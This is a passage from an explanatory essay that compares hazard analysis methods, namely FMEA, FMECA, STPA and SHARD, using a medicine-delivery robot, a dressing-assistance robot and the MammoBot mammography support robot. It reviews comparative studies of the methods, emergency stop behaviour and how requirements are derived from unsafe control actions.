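| Force sensor | Gives a false reading of a lighter load | The gripper opens before the user holds the box, and the box falls | The robot checks the reading while the gripper is empty |
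| Gripper motor | Loses power | The fingers open and the box falls | A position sensor shows the fingers moving without a command |
| Battery | A cell overheats | The battery catches fire | A temperature sensor inside the battery |

A full FMEA would list several failure modes for each part. The gripper motor, for instance, can also jam with the fingers closed. But an engineer could fill in most of the table without knowing that the user sees poorly or that a daughter sometimes gives them their tablets. Several of the unsafe control actions (UCAs) in the STPA depend on facts like these.

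### Which of the eight UCAs the FMEA finds

| UCA | Nearest row | Does the row lead to it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user approves a box whose label they cannot read | None | No |
| 2. The user does not order a stop while the arm presses on them | Microphone | Partly |
| 3. The planner orders a pick-up although several boxes match and the user has not chosen | None | No |
| 4. The planner orders a handover after the user has taken today's dose | None | No |
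| 5. The planner does not cancel when the user withdraws the request | Microphone, network link | Only if one of them has failed |
| 6. The planner orders a handover before the user is awake and upright | None | No |
| 7. The low-level controller opens the gripper before the user holds the box | Force sensor | Yes |
| 8. The low-level controller stops the base while the user leans on it | Battery | Partly |

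The force sensor row leads to UCA 7. In the loss scenario for that UCA, however, the sensor was accurate, because a hand brushing the box from below had made the load lighter. To guard against a false reading, an engineer might add a second sensor and let the gripper open only when the two readings match. Two working sensors would both measure the lighter load, so the gripper would still open and the box would fall.

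The microphone row comes close to UCA 2. If the microphone is dead and the user shouts "stop", the arm keeps pressing, and an engineer who records this will probably look for another way to stop the robot. But the row covers only a user who orders the stop, not one who is too frightened to speak or who waits because they expect the arm to draw back by itself.

UCA 5 is similar. A dead microphone or a dropped connection would keep "never mind, I've found them" from reaching the planner. The planner would also respond too late if it processed speech only after the current skill had ended, but no row covers that case, because the microphone and the connection both work.

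The battery row is related to UCA 8 because a designer might respond to an overheating cell by cutting the power at once. This stops the base, and a user who is leaning on the robot may fall. An engineer who reads "The robot stops" in an effect column would see the danger only if they knew that the user holds on to the robot while walking.

The FMEA does not identify the remaining four UCAs. In UCAs 3, 4 and 6, the camera, connection, planner software and arm all work as their designers intended. The user is responsible for UCA 1, but the FMEA's list of parts does not include the user.

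### Battery fires and failure rates

The STPA of the medicine robot missed the battery fire. None of its six hazards mentions fire, and none of the ten commands would start one. Any analyst could make the same omission, because one who does not think of fire in the first step of STPA is unlikely to arrive at it later. An analyst who does list fire as a hazard can find the overheating cell in the fourth step, as a cause. In an FMEA, the engineer has to consider how batteries fail once "battery" is on the list of parts.

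The falling box in the gripper motor row is also easier to find with FMEA. The fingers open without a command from any controller, so this is not a UCA. STPA covers it only in the fourth step, so a team that runs out of time after listing the UCAs will miss it.

Another advantage of FMEA is that engineers can attach failure rates to its rows. Suppose, for illustration, that a force sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours of use and a gripper motor loses power once in 10,000. A robot that works two hours a day runs for 730 hours a year. The manufacturer of 10,000 such robots should expect about 73 false readings and 730 motor failures a year, and would have good reason to improve the motor first. A manufacturer can measure these rates on a test bench. The rate at which a planner orders a second dose is much harder to measure, because it depends on how often the daughter visits and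 how often the user forgets, which differ from home to home.

Where engineers have no measured rates, they often score each row. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual procedure. The analyst rates the severity of the effect, the probability of the failure and the difficulty of detecting its cause, each from 1 to 5, and multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125. The paper's example is a system that brakes a car automatically when a collision is near. A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, tying with two other rows for the highest number in the analysis.

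These scores can be misleading. An attack that impersonates one of the car's sensors scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, while a warning display that stays blank scored 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, although the attack could cause a crash and the blank display only deprives the driver of a warning. The probability ratings for software are also judgements, which the analyst based partly on how complex each component was. But STPA has no ranking step, so it doesn't help a designer who can deal with only three of the eight UCAs choose which three.

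### A row for the wrong plan

An engineer could object that the planner row in the table is too narrow. FMEA can cover software that behaves wrongly as well as software that crashes, and Sulaman and colleagues used a version adapted for software. The engineer could then add a second planner row with the failure mode "issues a wrong plan" and the effect that the user takes medicine they should not take. This row seems to cover UCAs 3, 4 and 6.

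The engineer then has to fill in the detection column. The plan "go to the shelf, pick up the box, go to the armchair, hand over the box" is right at eight in the morning, when a dose is due, but wrong at ten, after the daughter has given the user a tablet. The commands are identical, so no check on the plan alone can distinguish the two cases. Someone has to specify that the plan is wrong if the user has already taken today's dose. The row omits this context, and without it a designer has no reason to provide a record of doses.

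The row also doesn't suggest a remedy. Engineers usually deal with a failing part by making it more reliable, but a more reliable planner would still order the second dose. Thomas (2012), a co-author of the STPA handbook, criticises fault trees on similar grounds in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. He writes that analysts often leave software errors out of the tree or put them all in a single box labelled "software failure" and go no further. One of his examples is a fault tree for aircraft collisions with a box for an air traffic controller who takes a conflict alert for a false alarm. To act on that box, engineers must find out why the controller would think so, which may be because the system has given too many false alarms before.

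The engineer can reasonably respond by splitting the row. "Planner orders a handover after the user has taken today's dose" could be one failure mode, and "planner orders a pick-up when several boxes match" could be another. The FMEA format allows this, and an FMEA with those rows would warn the designer as well as the STPA does. But to write them, the engineer had to take the planner's commands one at a time and ask when each would be dangerous, which is the third step of STPA. FMEA has no such step, so whether the rows get written depends on the team's experience and imagination.

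Splitting the row also leaves a problem with UCAs 1 and 3, in which the planner and the user each rely on the other. An engineer could list the user's check as the detection for the planner's error, and the planner's choice as the detection for the user's error. If the engineer rates the planner's error 5 for severity, 3 for probability and 4 for difficulty of detection, the product is 60. Counting the user's approval as a check might lower the last rating to 2 and the product to 30. The engineer could halve the score for the user's error in the same way, although neither check exists. Sulaman and colleagues note that FMEA can analyse only one cause of an effect at a time, which makes this mistake hard to notice.

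Some older methods, such as functional hazard analysis, begin with what a system is supposed to do instead of with its parts, so they start closer to the planner's commands. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* evaluates functional hazard analysis and STPA for systems made up of interacting, software-heavy systems, and concludes that STPA is the better choice.

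### What each method missed on the same machine

Much of the evidence in favour of STPA comes from people who developed it. Sulaman and colleagues cite a study of an unmanned Japanese cargo spacecraft, with Leveson and Thomas among its authors, which concluded that STPA had identified every cause found in the older analyses and more. Because of such ties, Sulaman and colleagues made their own comparison on the car-braking system, which warns the driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. One of them had already analysed the system with STPA in an earlier study, which judged the method effective and efficient (Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues, 2014). For the new study, a second analyst who had not looked at the earlier results performed an FMEA from the same documents.

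The STPA found 22 hazards and the FMEA found 21, for a total of 30 different hazards. The study uses "hazard" loosely, and many of its entries are closer to UCAs or failure modes. According to the study's text, 13 hazards appear in both analyses, nine only in the STPA and eight only in the FMEA. The study's list of matched hazards gives slightly different counts because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA rows each. In that list, the 13 shared FMEA rows correspond to 11 STPA hazards, and the other 11 STPA hazards appear only in the STPA.

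Three of those 11 concern brakes that come on unnecessarily. An STPA analyst has to consider this case because the method requires looking for contexts in which giving a command is dangerous. The FMEA analyst concentrated on brakes, warnings and sensors that do not work. The nearest row in the FMEA covers the whole system continuing to run when it should have stopped. Yet Sulaman and colleagues use false activation of the brakes as an example of a failure mode when explaining FMEA, so the method could have included it.

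The hazards that appear only in the FMEA include an operating system that responds too slowly, the attacker who impersonates a sensor, and failures to switch between automatic and manual braking in either direction. The two switching failures are among the three rows with the top score of 80. STPA ought to find this kind of problem, since command passes from one controller to another. This result contradicts the STPA handbook's claim that, in every evaluation, STPA found everything the traditional methods found.

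The two methods differed less in the kinds of hazard they found than STPA's supporters would expect. Both found many software errors. Two of the hazards found only by STPA involved interactions between components, while none of the eight found only by FMEA did. The clearest difference was that the STPA described causes in more detail, especially where a signal arrived late or not at all. Neither analysis found a hazard due to human error, and Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system may involve too little human input to show one. The medicine robot involves a great deal of human input, so we can't tell from their study which method is better at finding a UCA such as an approval given without reading the label.

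People have a larger part in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, a University of Queensland study by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues. In 2021 the researchers held three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine people from the mining industry. One covered driverless haul trucks, another an automated coal face, and the third a remotely controlled coal processing plant. Each group spent about 75 minutes on each of four methods, including STPA and FMECA, which is FMEA with a ranking of how critical each failure is.

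Hassall and colleagues concluded that the methods identified similar information. In the example of driverless haul trucks, a worker who wants to approach a truck must first pause it from a screen. Both the STPA and FMECA tables include the worker picking the wrong truck, but the STPA table adds that the truck may stop too early, close to another vehicle or an intersection, or too late to avoid a collision. For the command that sets where a truck loads, the FMECA table lists only a loading bay that is missing or in the wrong place. The STPA table also covers steps done in the wrong order. If the digger operator creates a new bay before sending away the truck in the old one, that truck moves to the new bay.

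However, the FMECA table contains problems that the STPA table lacks, such as a satellite positioning failure that puts a vehicle in the wrong place on the map, and dust or scratches that make the screen hard to read. The group filled in eight rows of the FMECA table but considered only two truck commands under STPA, which required them to draw the control structure first. The group ran out of time with both methods, so a problem may be missing from either table only because they had not reached it.

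The FMECA identified the danger of acting on the wrong truck because the group did not limit it to parts. Its rows include human actions such as "pausing a truck" and "restarting" one. This supports the engineer who wants to split the planner's row, since a team can put commands into an FMEA and find some of the same dangers as with STPA. However, the participants found it hard to keep the FMECA focused on the interaction between people and machines, because it kept drawing their attention back to the equipment.

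### The method or the analyst

Differences in skill could explain much of what Sulaman and colleagues found. Each method had a single analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had five years in research. Someone who has spent two decades with safety-critical systems may think of a failed switch to manual braking whichever method they use. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have affected the results. The three cases of unneeded braking are better evidence for STPA itself, because they are answers to a question that it requires every analyst to ask.

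The count of unique hazards also depends on how strictly the researchers matched them. For example, they list incorrect input from the obstacle detection system, which a faulty camera or radar can cause, as a hazard found only by the STPA, and an error in the radar and camera as one found only by the FMEA. Another reader could easily treat these as the same hazard.

In the mining workshops the same people used every method, so differences in skill between groups cannot explain why the tables differ, but the order of the methods might. FMECA always came second and STPA last, after participants had discussed the same machines for most of a day. By then they could reuse earlier ideas but were probably tired. After the workshops, participants rated STPA 3.83 out of 5 for effectiveness and FMECA 3.70, a negligible difference in so small a group, particularly as the ratings from the haul truck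 workshop are missing. They found STPA harder to learn, rating it 3.25 for ease of learning against 3.63 for FMECA. They gave the highest effectiveness rating, 3.96, to a method that examines how people make decisions.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) did more to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software of a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis once, on a different system each time, so that no method always had the strongest group or the easiest system. The students trained for two hours on each method and then had two hours to produce a common list of safety requirements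 for the software.

| Method | Average share of the requirements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 88 minutes |

STPA yielded about 36% more requirements than FMEA and took about 23% longer. If the two methods were equally productive, a difference in yield this large would arise by chance about one time in 50 (p = 0.021). But that estimate rests on only three group reports per method, so one unusually productive group could have changed it considerably.

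Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call each method's share of the requirements "recall", but it is closer to a measure of how long the lists were than of how much each method missed. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which can happen only if no two methods ever produced the same requirement, or if a requirement that two methods produced counted twice in the total. The first is hard to believe, because all three groups analysed the same train door. A group that divided one requirement into two would therefore have raised its score, and the figures don't show which requirements were unique to STPA. The gap was smaller when the researchers sorted the requirements into types, with STPA covering 70% of the types on average and FMEA 63%. Part of that classification came from Leveson's own list of control flaws.

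Assigning students to groups at random rules out the simplest explanation based on skill, but their inexperience may still have favoured STPA. Only one student had practical experience of hazard analysis. Sulaman and colleagues found that analysts need experience to identify failure modes, whereas STPA's fixed questions make unsafe commands easy to find. If that is right, experienced analysts might narrow the gap, because they would already know how doors and brakes fail. Few people have comparable experience of how language models fail in homes, so a team analysing the medicine robot would be closer to the students' level of experience with its planner, though not with its gripper motor. None of the machines in these comparisons had a language model.

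Hassall and colleagues screened more than 600 papers, kept 20 and described the comparisons between traditional and newer methods as equivocal. They propose a combined method in which the team draws the control structure, uses STPA's questions to find what could go wrong with each command, and ranks the results by consequence and likelihood, as in FMECA. For the medicine robot, the resulting table could have rows for the handover of a second dose and for the battery fire, if the team also kept a list of parts. The team could take the likelihood of the fire from the battery maker's tests, but they would have to estimate the likelihood of the second dose or observe the robot in real homes.

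## A robot that helps people dress

A robot that helps someone dress has to stay in contact with them throughout, while one that brings medicine touches them only briefly. In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy and colleagues (2021) analysed the hazards of using a Baxter, a two-armed research robot, to help a person into a jacket or surgical gown. The work was part of I-DRESS, a project on dressing aids for people with disabilities and for health workers who need protective clothing. Because the robot follows a programmed sequence and has no language-model planner, the study shows how hazard analysis works for close physical care but not for planners.

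The robot first asks whether the person wants help. When they say yes, it finds the garment, picks it up and holds it where they can comfortably put it on. The session ends when they confirm aloud that they are dressed. The requirements in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* include responding to a voice command within a second, locating the person to within 5 millimetres and following a limb through movements of up to 200 millimetres, though a person who stumbles can easily move further.

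### One method for the robot, another for the user

The researchers used SHARD to look for robot errors and STPA to look for user errors. For the robot, they drew a flowchart of the task in Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for describing software, and applied SHARD's five guide words to each step. At the step where the robot moves the garment, for example, "early" means the garment moves before the robot has a valid path.

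The researchers found that SHARD suited the flow of the software but covered people only superficially, so they used STPA to analyze the user's actions. They divided the session into stages and listed what a user could do wrong in each, then added errors that could occur at any stage. One researcher carried out both analyses, and another assessed how well the methods had worked. A later study of a robot for mammography also used both methods.

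Delgado Bellamy and colleagues report 105 hazards from robot errors and 41 from user errors. They say the flowchart has 20 nodes, which would give 100 entries with five guide words for each node, but their full list has 21 nodes, which accounts for the 105. Of the 41 user errors, 33 belong to a particular stage and eight could occur at any time.

Calling all of these entries hazards is generous. The researchers gave each one a rough severity level, and a tally of the two lists gives the following totals:

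| Level | Meaning | Robot errors (SHARD) | User errors (STPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Serious injury, such as a sprain | 34 | 8 |
| Medium | Minor injury, such as a bruise | 3 | 14 |
| Low | Discomfort | 8 | 8 |
| Annoyance | The user has to wait or becomes distracted | 27 | 4 |
| No hazard | | 18 | 7 |
| Not applicable | | 15 | 0 |
| Total | | 105 | 41 |

The 15 entries marked "not applicable" come from three nodes at which no guide word produced anything. Other entries are repeated, with the same five appearing at two nodes for detecting the user's posture, and likewise at two nodes for planning the arm's path. In the user list, four of the eight high-severity entries describe the same error, a user who moves or changes posture, at different stages. Both totals therefore depend on how finely the researchers divided the task.

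The robot list has 45 entries that involve injury or discomfort, and the user list has 30. Even these counts don't show which method is better, because each method covered a different half of the system. A fair comparison would apply both SHARD and STPA to each half. The researchers also meant the user list only to provide a wide enough range of errors to explore their ideas.

### What the user can do wrong

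Six of the 41 user errors show what the analysis produced:

| Error | Cause | Effect | Proposed protection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is about to collide with the robot | They lose their balance | Injury | Offer support or remind them to sit; proximity sensors; an arm that gives way when pushed | High |
| The user becomes distracted | Something else attracts their attention | They may collide with the moving robot | Monitor their attention and link it directly to the robot's safety responses | High |
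| The user is already wearing the garment | Confusion | They struggle, and the forces on them are high | Recognise their clothing by camera; ask them if in doubt | Medium |
| The user changes their mind | New information or a change of plan | The task has to stop or jump to another stage | Ask the user, and look for other signs of what they want | Medium |
| The user gives the robot the wrong feedback | The robot has not communicated clearly | A collision, or a jump to the wrong stage | Give clear spoken instructions and repeat them on a screen | Medium |
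| The user applies too little force | Limited mobility | The robot cannot finish the task | Measure the force and compare it with the user's profile; call someone | Low |

The protection in the third row is weak because, when the camera leaves any doubt, the robot asks a user who is confused about what they are wearing. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues recommend that users check the robot's perception and supervise its behaviour, although they accept that physical and cognitive impairments may make this difficult. The medicine robot has a similar weakness when it relies on approval from a user who cannot read the label.

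Most of these entries are not unsafe control actions (UCAs) as the STPA handbook defines them, because they record causes and effects but not a command, its type and the context in which it is dangerous. Changing one's mind is harmless while the jacket is still on its hook, but not when one arm is in a sleeve and the user orders the robot to stop. Some entries aren't commands, such as television audio that the robot mistakes for speech or a jacket that is missing from its place. A full STPA would identify the television audio in the fourth step, as a cause.

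The study has a flowchart of the dressing sequence and a chart of user errors by stage, but no control structure. Because the study examined only the user as a controller, STPA could not identify the robot's unsafe commands, such as an order to pull the sleeve while the user's elbow is bent the wrong way. It also could not show what feedback the user and the robot need from each other.

The separate lists for the robot and the user divide the beginning and end of one accident. In the robot list, the software takes too long to process a request, and the user becomes distracted and forgets that the robot is moving. The level is "annoyance". In the user list, a distracted user may collide with the moving robot, and the level is "high". An analyst who traced the accident from the robot's delay to the collision would have a strong reason to make the robot announce its movements, but the researchers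 attach that measure only to the entry about annoyance.

### Annoyance, bystanders and timing

One of the study's more useful ideas is to include annoyance. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues use the term for harmless mistakes, false alarms and bad timing that can distract users or make them lose trust in the robot. The effect may build up over months. They argue that an engineer working alone may lack the clinical knowledge to judge it.

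Whether annoyance belongs in an STPA depends on the losses the stakeholders choose in the first step. If injury is the only loss, annoyance matters only when it leads to injury. If the stakeholders also want to prevent users from giving up on the robot, annoyance can lead to a loss directly. According to the user list, an impatient user makes it less likely that anyone will use the system.

False alarms can also weaken a protection by annoying the user. The researchers recommend a low force threshold for detecting a snagged garment until the robot has learned what is normal for its user. With a low threshold, the robot will more often stop and ask about a snag that isn't there. The researchers mark a false alarm as "no hazard", which is reasonable for a single one, but after twenty the user may tell the robot to carry on without looking at the sleeve.

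The researchers pay little attention to other people and animals. If a second person enters while the robot is working out the user's posture, the robot may track the newcomer or respond to their voice. The researchers rate this entry "no hazard" and propose asking whether someone else is in the room as protection. They acknowledge that they considered how bystanders could distract or injure the user, but not how the robot could injure a relative or a pet.

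They also conclude that the methods may not fully cover the timing of joint actions. SHARD has guide words for early and late, but 10 of the 21 "early" entries are empty, and several of the others compare the robot's action with the previous software step instead of the user's movement. The user errors are not sorted by STPA's four types of UCA, the third of which covers timing, so nothing prompted the analyst to ask what happens if the user pushes an arm forward before the sleeve is open or says "done" before the second arm is in.

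Neither method prompts analysts to consider harm from repetition. One dressing session may go perfectly, but a person whom a robot dresses every day could become dependent on it. The researchers suggest adding "periodically" to SHARD's guide words, or counting how often the robot repeats each step and having health professionals assess the effect.

Each addition makes the analysis larger. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues worry about state explosion, where the number of situations to consider grows rapidly because users, relatives, pets and health conditions can combine in many ways. Engineers usually adapt these methods to each task by hand, which the researchers think could become unfeasible. They did not measure how long their own analyses took, so the study does not show how large an analysis would have to be for that to happen.

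### When an emergency stop is unsafe

Safety standards often recommend an emergency stop to prevent collisions. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues object that a stop could harm a person the robot is dressing or helping to balance. They raise this objection in their review of the standards, not as a result of either hazard analysis. In the robot list, a safety lockout that keeps the garment from moving has the effect "user waits" and counts as an annoyance. The proposed measures for a user who wanders into the robot's path include an emergency stop, with no mention of when stopping would be dangerous.

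Suppose the user is standing with one arm halfway into a sleeve behind their back when someone presses the emergency stop. If the robot's joints lock, the sleeve traps the user's arm, and they may fall while trying to pull free. If the joints go slack, the weight of the robot's arm may drag on the user's shoulder. But not stopping is also unsafe if the sleeve is twisting the user's arm. A constraint that requires the robot to stop on command must therefore also specify how it stops and what it does with the sleeve.

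A European Commission document requires emergency stop devices to stop dangerous functions as quickly as possible "without creating any further risks". The fastest stop may itself create further risks. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the three stop categories in IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 slows the machine under control and then cuts the power, and category 2 slows it under control and leaves the power on. With the power on, a dressing robot could still loosen the sleeve or continue to support the user.

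Humanoid robots have a further problem, because they need power to stay upright. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) contrasts them with fixed arms and wheeled vehicles, which engineers can make safe by using a certified system to cut the power. A walking humanoid would fall without power, and no certified alternative exists yet.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes keeping a humanoid in states from which a backup controller can reliably make it stable. In simulations of a Unitree G1 humanoid, the controller in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) brought the robot to a stable stand in 96.4% of 179,650 tests that began from unfamiliar movements. A stable robot can still leave a person off balance, so the designer of a dressing robot would also have to keep the user in positions where it is safe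 for the robot to stop. Keeping the user seated is one simple way to make more of the session safe to interrupt.

Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, tested responses that a robot can try before stopping completely. They started from an earlier SHARD and STPA analysis of dressing, which they considered too simplified. To see what real dressing involves, they recorded an occupational therapist pulling a sleeve onto seven healthy people who imitated the stiff arm postures that can follow a stroke.

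The robot, a single arm that dresses a seated person, treats a force above 35 newtons as dangerous. When the force exceeds that, it pauses, lets the user move the robot's arm by hand, and asks in a text chat whether they can free the sleeve. If they can't, the robot can pull back and try another path, but it gives up if its attempts keep failing. If the user reports pain, the robot slows down, and if they still want it slower at its minimum speed, it abandons the task.

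The researchers deliberately snagged the garment in trials with two healthy members of their own group. Users resolved 25 of 31 serious snags, and in separate trials the robot resolved 20 of 23 by itself. In three further trials without the staged responses, the force rose to between about 40 and 60 newtons, and each trial ended when the participant pressed the emergency stop. The staged responses helped, but these participants could press a button and type a message. Someone with a weak hand, or with their good arm in the sleeve, might be unable to do either.

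In nine of the 21 trials with staged responses, nobody resolved the snag and the robot abandoned the session. A companion paper, *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025), sets a limit of 10% on the probability that the robot abandons the task. The trials do not show whether the robot would meet this limit in ordinary use, because the snags were deliberate. The limit could also lead a robot to keep pulling when it should give up. This is partly why it matters that the paper's model assigns a penalty of 10 to a snag that gets worse undetected and only 5 to an abandoned session.

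## A robot that supports patients during mammography

During a mammogram, or breast X-ray, the patient must lean into a machine and hold still in positions that people with weak upper bodies often cannot keep. Staff can't hold these patients up without receiving too much radiation. MammoBot, a research prototype that the University of York is developing, is meant to support them instead. The university describes two robotic arms that take a patient's weight and turn them into position, while force sensors and infrared cameras provide feedback on their posture.

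*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* combines SHARD with STPA, as the dressing study did, but treats the radiographer and the patient as separate controllers. It also records which method led to each safety requirement. The robot, MammoBot, works in a hospital, follows a fixed workflow and does not use a language model to plan its steps.

### Eight steps and ten checks

Before the robot does anything, the radiographer and sometimes a carer help the patient into roughly the right posture, often in a wheelchair. The radiographer then adjusts the robot's supports under the patient's arms. The workflow has eight steps:

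1. The robot starts up and tests its hardware, sensors and software.
2. It identifies which X-ray view comes next.
3. It determines the patient's posture from thermal images, which protect privacy better than ordinary video.
4. It plans a path for its arms, and the radiographer reviews the plan.
5. It moves the patient slowly into position, using the force sensors at its wrists to avoid pressing too hard.
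6. It makes small corrections.
7. The radiographer takes the X-ray while the arms hold still.
8. The arms relax and release the patient.

The workflow repeats until the radiographer has all the images. Breast Cancer Now's *Creating a robotic assistant to help everyone access breast screening* gives the usual number as four, two of each breast. The workflow has ten checks between its steps, such as whether the planned path is valid, whether anyone has asked the robot to stop, and whether the patient is all right.

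For the SHARD analysis, radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts worked together. They applied the five guide words to the eight steps and ten checks, left out combinations that made no sense, and recorded 77 deviations. A tally of their ratings gives these totals:

| Guide word | High | Medium | Low | Annoyance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
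| Commission | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Early | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Late | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Value | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 33 | 19 | 11 | 14 | 77 |

Acting early is much more dangerous than acting late. If the robot plans its path too early, it relies on the posture of someone who is still moving. If it releases the patient too early, they lose their support. A late action usually just makes the patient wait. The two late deviations rated high are slow detection of a fault and a slow response to a request to stop. A robot that is unsure should therefore generally wait, but nothing should delay a stop.

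The ratings are judgements, and some are hard to reconcile. The team gave a low rating to a session that ends before the radiographer has taken every X-ray and a high rating to a failure to request a necessary retake, although either could leave a cancer undetected.

### The radiographer's errors and the patient's

The STPA covers only what the radiographer and the patient do, because the researchers had already examined the robot's own faults with SHARD. It produced 35 unsafe control actions (UCAs). The table of their causes and effects doesn't show who is responsible for each, but from the causes, the radiographer appears to be responsible for about 23 and the patient for about 12. By that count, 14 of the radiographer's UCAs and five of the patient's are rated high.

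Two of the radiographer's UCAs concern approvals. In one, the radiographer approves a movement plan without reviewing its safety margins, so the robot may follow an unsafe path. In the other, the radiographer is in a hurry and triggers the X-ray before checking that the patient's posture is stable. If the image is blurred, the first exposure was useless and the patient needs another. The proposed safeguard locks the X-ray until the posture is stable.

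Two of the patient's UCAs concern communication. A patient who has difficulty communicating may not report discomfort, so the robot carries on. The researchers recommend a stop signal that takes little effort to give. A patient may also think the session is over and move away before the arms have returned to their resting position, risking a collision. The researchers recommend requiring the arms to be safely at rest before the robot releases the patient.

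Treating the patient and the radiographer as separate roles matters because their failures need different remedies. The robot may keep moving while a patient is in pain because the patient cannot say so or because the radiographer misses the signs. An easier stop signal helps with the first problem, but the second needs an alert that escalates until the radiographer responds. An analyst who wrote only "the user does not stop the robot" could easily provide one remedy and overlook the other.

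Like the dressing study, the analysis is based on a task diagram and has no control structure, so it includes events that are not commands, such as an involuntary movement during the X-ray. In a control structure, such a movement would be something the robot must detect.

The researchers also list seven common user errors that can occur at any step:

- missing or forgetting a required step
- receiving unclear feedback from the robot
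- misreading a status indicator
- acting too early or too late
- trusting the automation too much
- having a physical or cognitive limitation that makes it hard to interact with the robot
- misunderstanding an instruction

Unclear feedback and physical limitations are causes of unsafe commands, not errors by the user, so they belong in loss scenarios.

Over-trust is a problem for experts too. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported on a study of radiologists who read mammograms with the help of AI. They dealt well with false alarms. The greater danger came when the AI flagged nothing, which could lead them to search the image less carefully. Supervising a robot is a different task, but a display that shows "posture valid" could have a similar effect on a radiographer, and training alone may not prevent it.

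### From unsafe commands to requirements

The researchers had written 19 requirements before they began the hazard analyses. They then revised all 19 and added eight. Two of the additions show how a UCA leads to a requirement.

A radiographer who trusts the automation too much may accept the robot's reading of the patient's posture before the patient has settled. The robot then plans its movement from a posture the patient no longer has. To prevent this, the researchers recommend confirming that the posture is stable. The resulting requirement, R21, sets a minimum stabilisation period after any change of posture, interruption or repositioning. During this period, the robot may not plan a movement and nobody may take an X-ray.

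R21 does not specify how long the period should be, whereas other requirements contain figures engineers can test, such as a response within one second or a posture accurate to 5 millimetres. A longer wait gives the robot a steadier posture to work from, but it keeps the patient in a tiring position, and a patient who tires and shifts would restart the wait. The researchers would probably need trials with patients to find a suitable length.

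The second example, R23, covers resuming after an interruption. The original requirements let the radiographer or the patient stop the session immediately, but did not specify what the robot must check before resuming. Suppose the robot's movement startles the patient, who pulls back an arm, and the radiographer stops the robot. The patient settles in a slightly different position and the radiographer presses "continue". If the robot follows its stored path, it moves towards where the arm used to be.

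The STPA includes a startled patient who moves and a radiographer who reuses an outdated plan. The recommendations are to pause when the patient moves unexpectedly and to discard the old plan. R23 combines these into one requirement that, after an interruption, a fault or an unexpected movement, the robot must recheck the patient's posture, the planned path and the patient's readiness before movement or X-rays can resume.

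The eight new requirements, with the method that the researchers credit for each, are:

| Requirement | What it demands | Method |
|---|---|---|
| R20 | No single user action can start a movement, an X-ray or a release; each needs several steps or sources of confirmation | SHARD |
| R21 | A stabilisation period follows every change of posture, interruption or repositioning | SHARD |
| R22 | The robot shows when an automated decision is provisional, unstable or awaiting confirmation | STPA |
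| R23 | The robot repeats its checks after an interruption, fault or unexpected movement | Both |
| R24 | The X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms | Both |
| R25 | After a fault, an interruption or an abandoned session, the arms go to a preset posture with low force and low rigidity | SHARD |
| R26 | It is always clear whether the system or the radiographer decides to go on to the next step | STPA |
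| R27 | The patient confirms that they have understood critical instructions | STPA |

The researchers credit ten of the 19 revised requirements to SHARD alone, four to STPA alone and five to both. With the new requirements included, the totals are 13 for SHARD alone, seven for STPA alone and seven for both.

The requirements credited only to STPA mostly concern what people know and tell each other, while those credited only to SHARD mostly concern checks, sequences and stops. This fits how the researchers divided the work, since the STPA covered only people's actions. Because of that division, and because the STPA was done after SHARD, the counts don't show which method is better, as with the dressing robot.

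The credits are also less exact than they appear in the table. The table lists R21 as a SHARD requirement, although the researchers write elsewhere that the STPA also supports stabilisation periods. They credit STPA alone with the revised rule that someone must check on the patient before each X-ray and major movement, but the SHARD analysis also gives a missed check a high rating and recommends a mandatory check before every new step. The researchers also claim that combining the methods revealed hazards that either alone would probably have missed, but the same division of work means this was not tested.

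### Timing, misread states and broken parts

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* concludes that many hazards come from bad timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than from component failures. The lists support the claim about these three causes better than they support ruling out component failures.

In the SHARD analysis, 26 of the 77 deviations are "early" or "late", as are nine of the 33 rated high. But two of SHARD's five guide words concern timing, so any SHARD analysis is likely to produce a large share of timing problems. Among the 35 UCAs, about 13 involve timing or a misread state, judging by their causes and effects. Nine more involve a patient who moves, takes up the wrong posture or can't communicate. The remaining 13 are mostly skipped checks, ignored warnings and misplaced trust.

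"Many" is therefore fair, but the contrast with component failures is less well supported. A broken part could not have appeared among the UCAs, because the researchers limited them to human actions. The SHARD analysis does list failed cameras, corrupt memory and faulty calibration as causes. Calibration problems are possible causes of five of the nine "value" deviations with a high rating. The researchers did not count how many deviations had each kind of cause.

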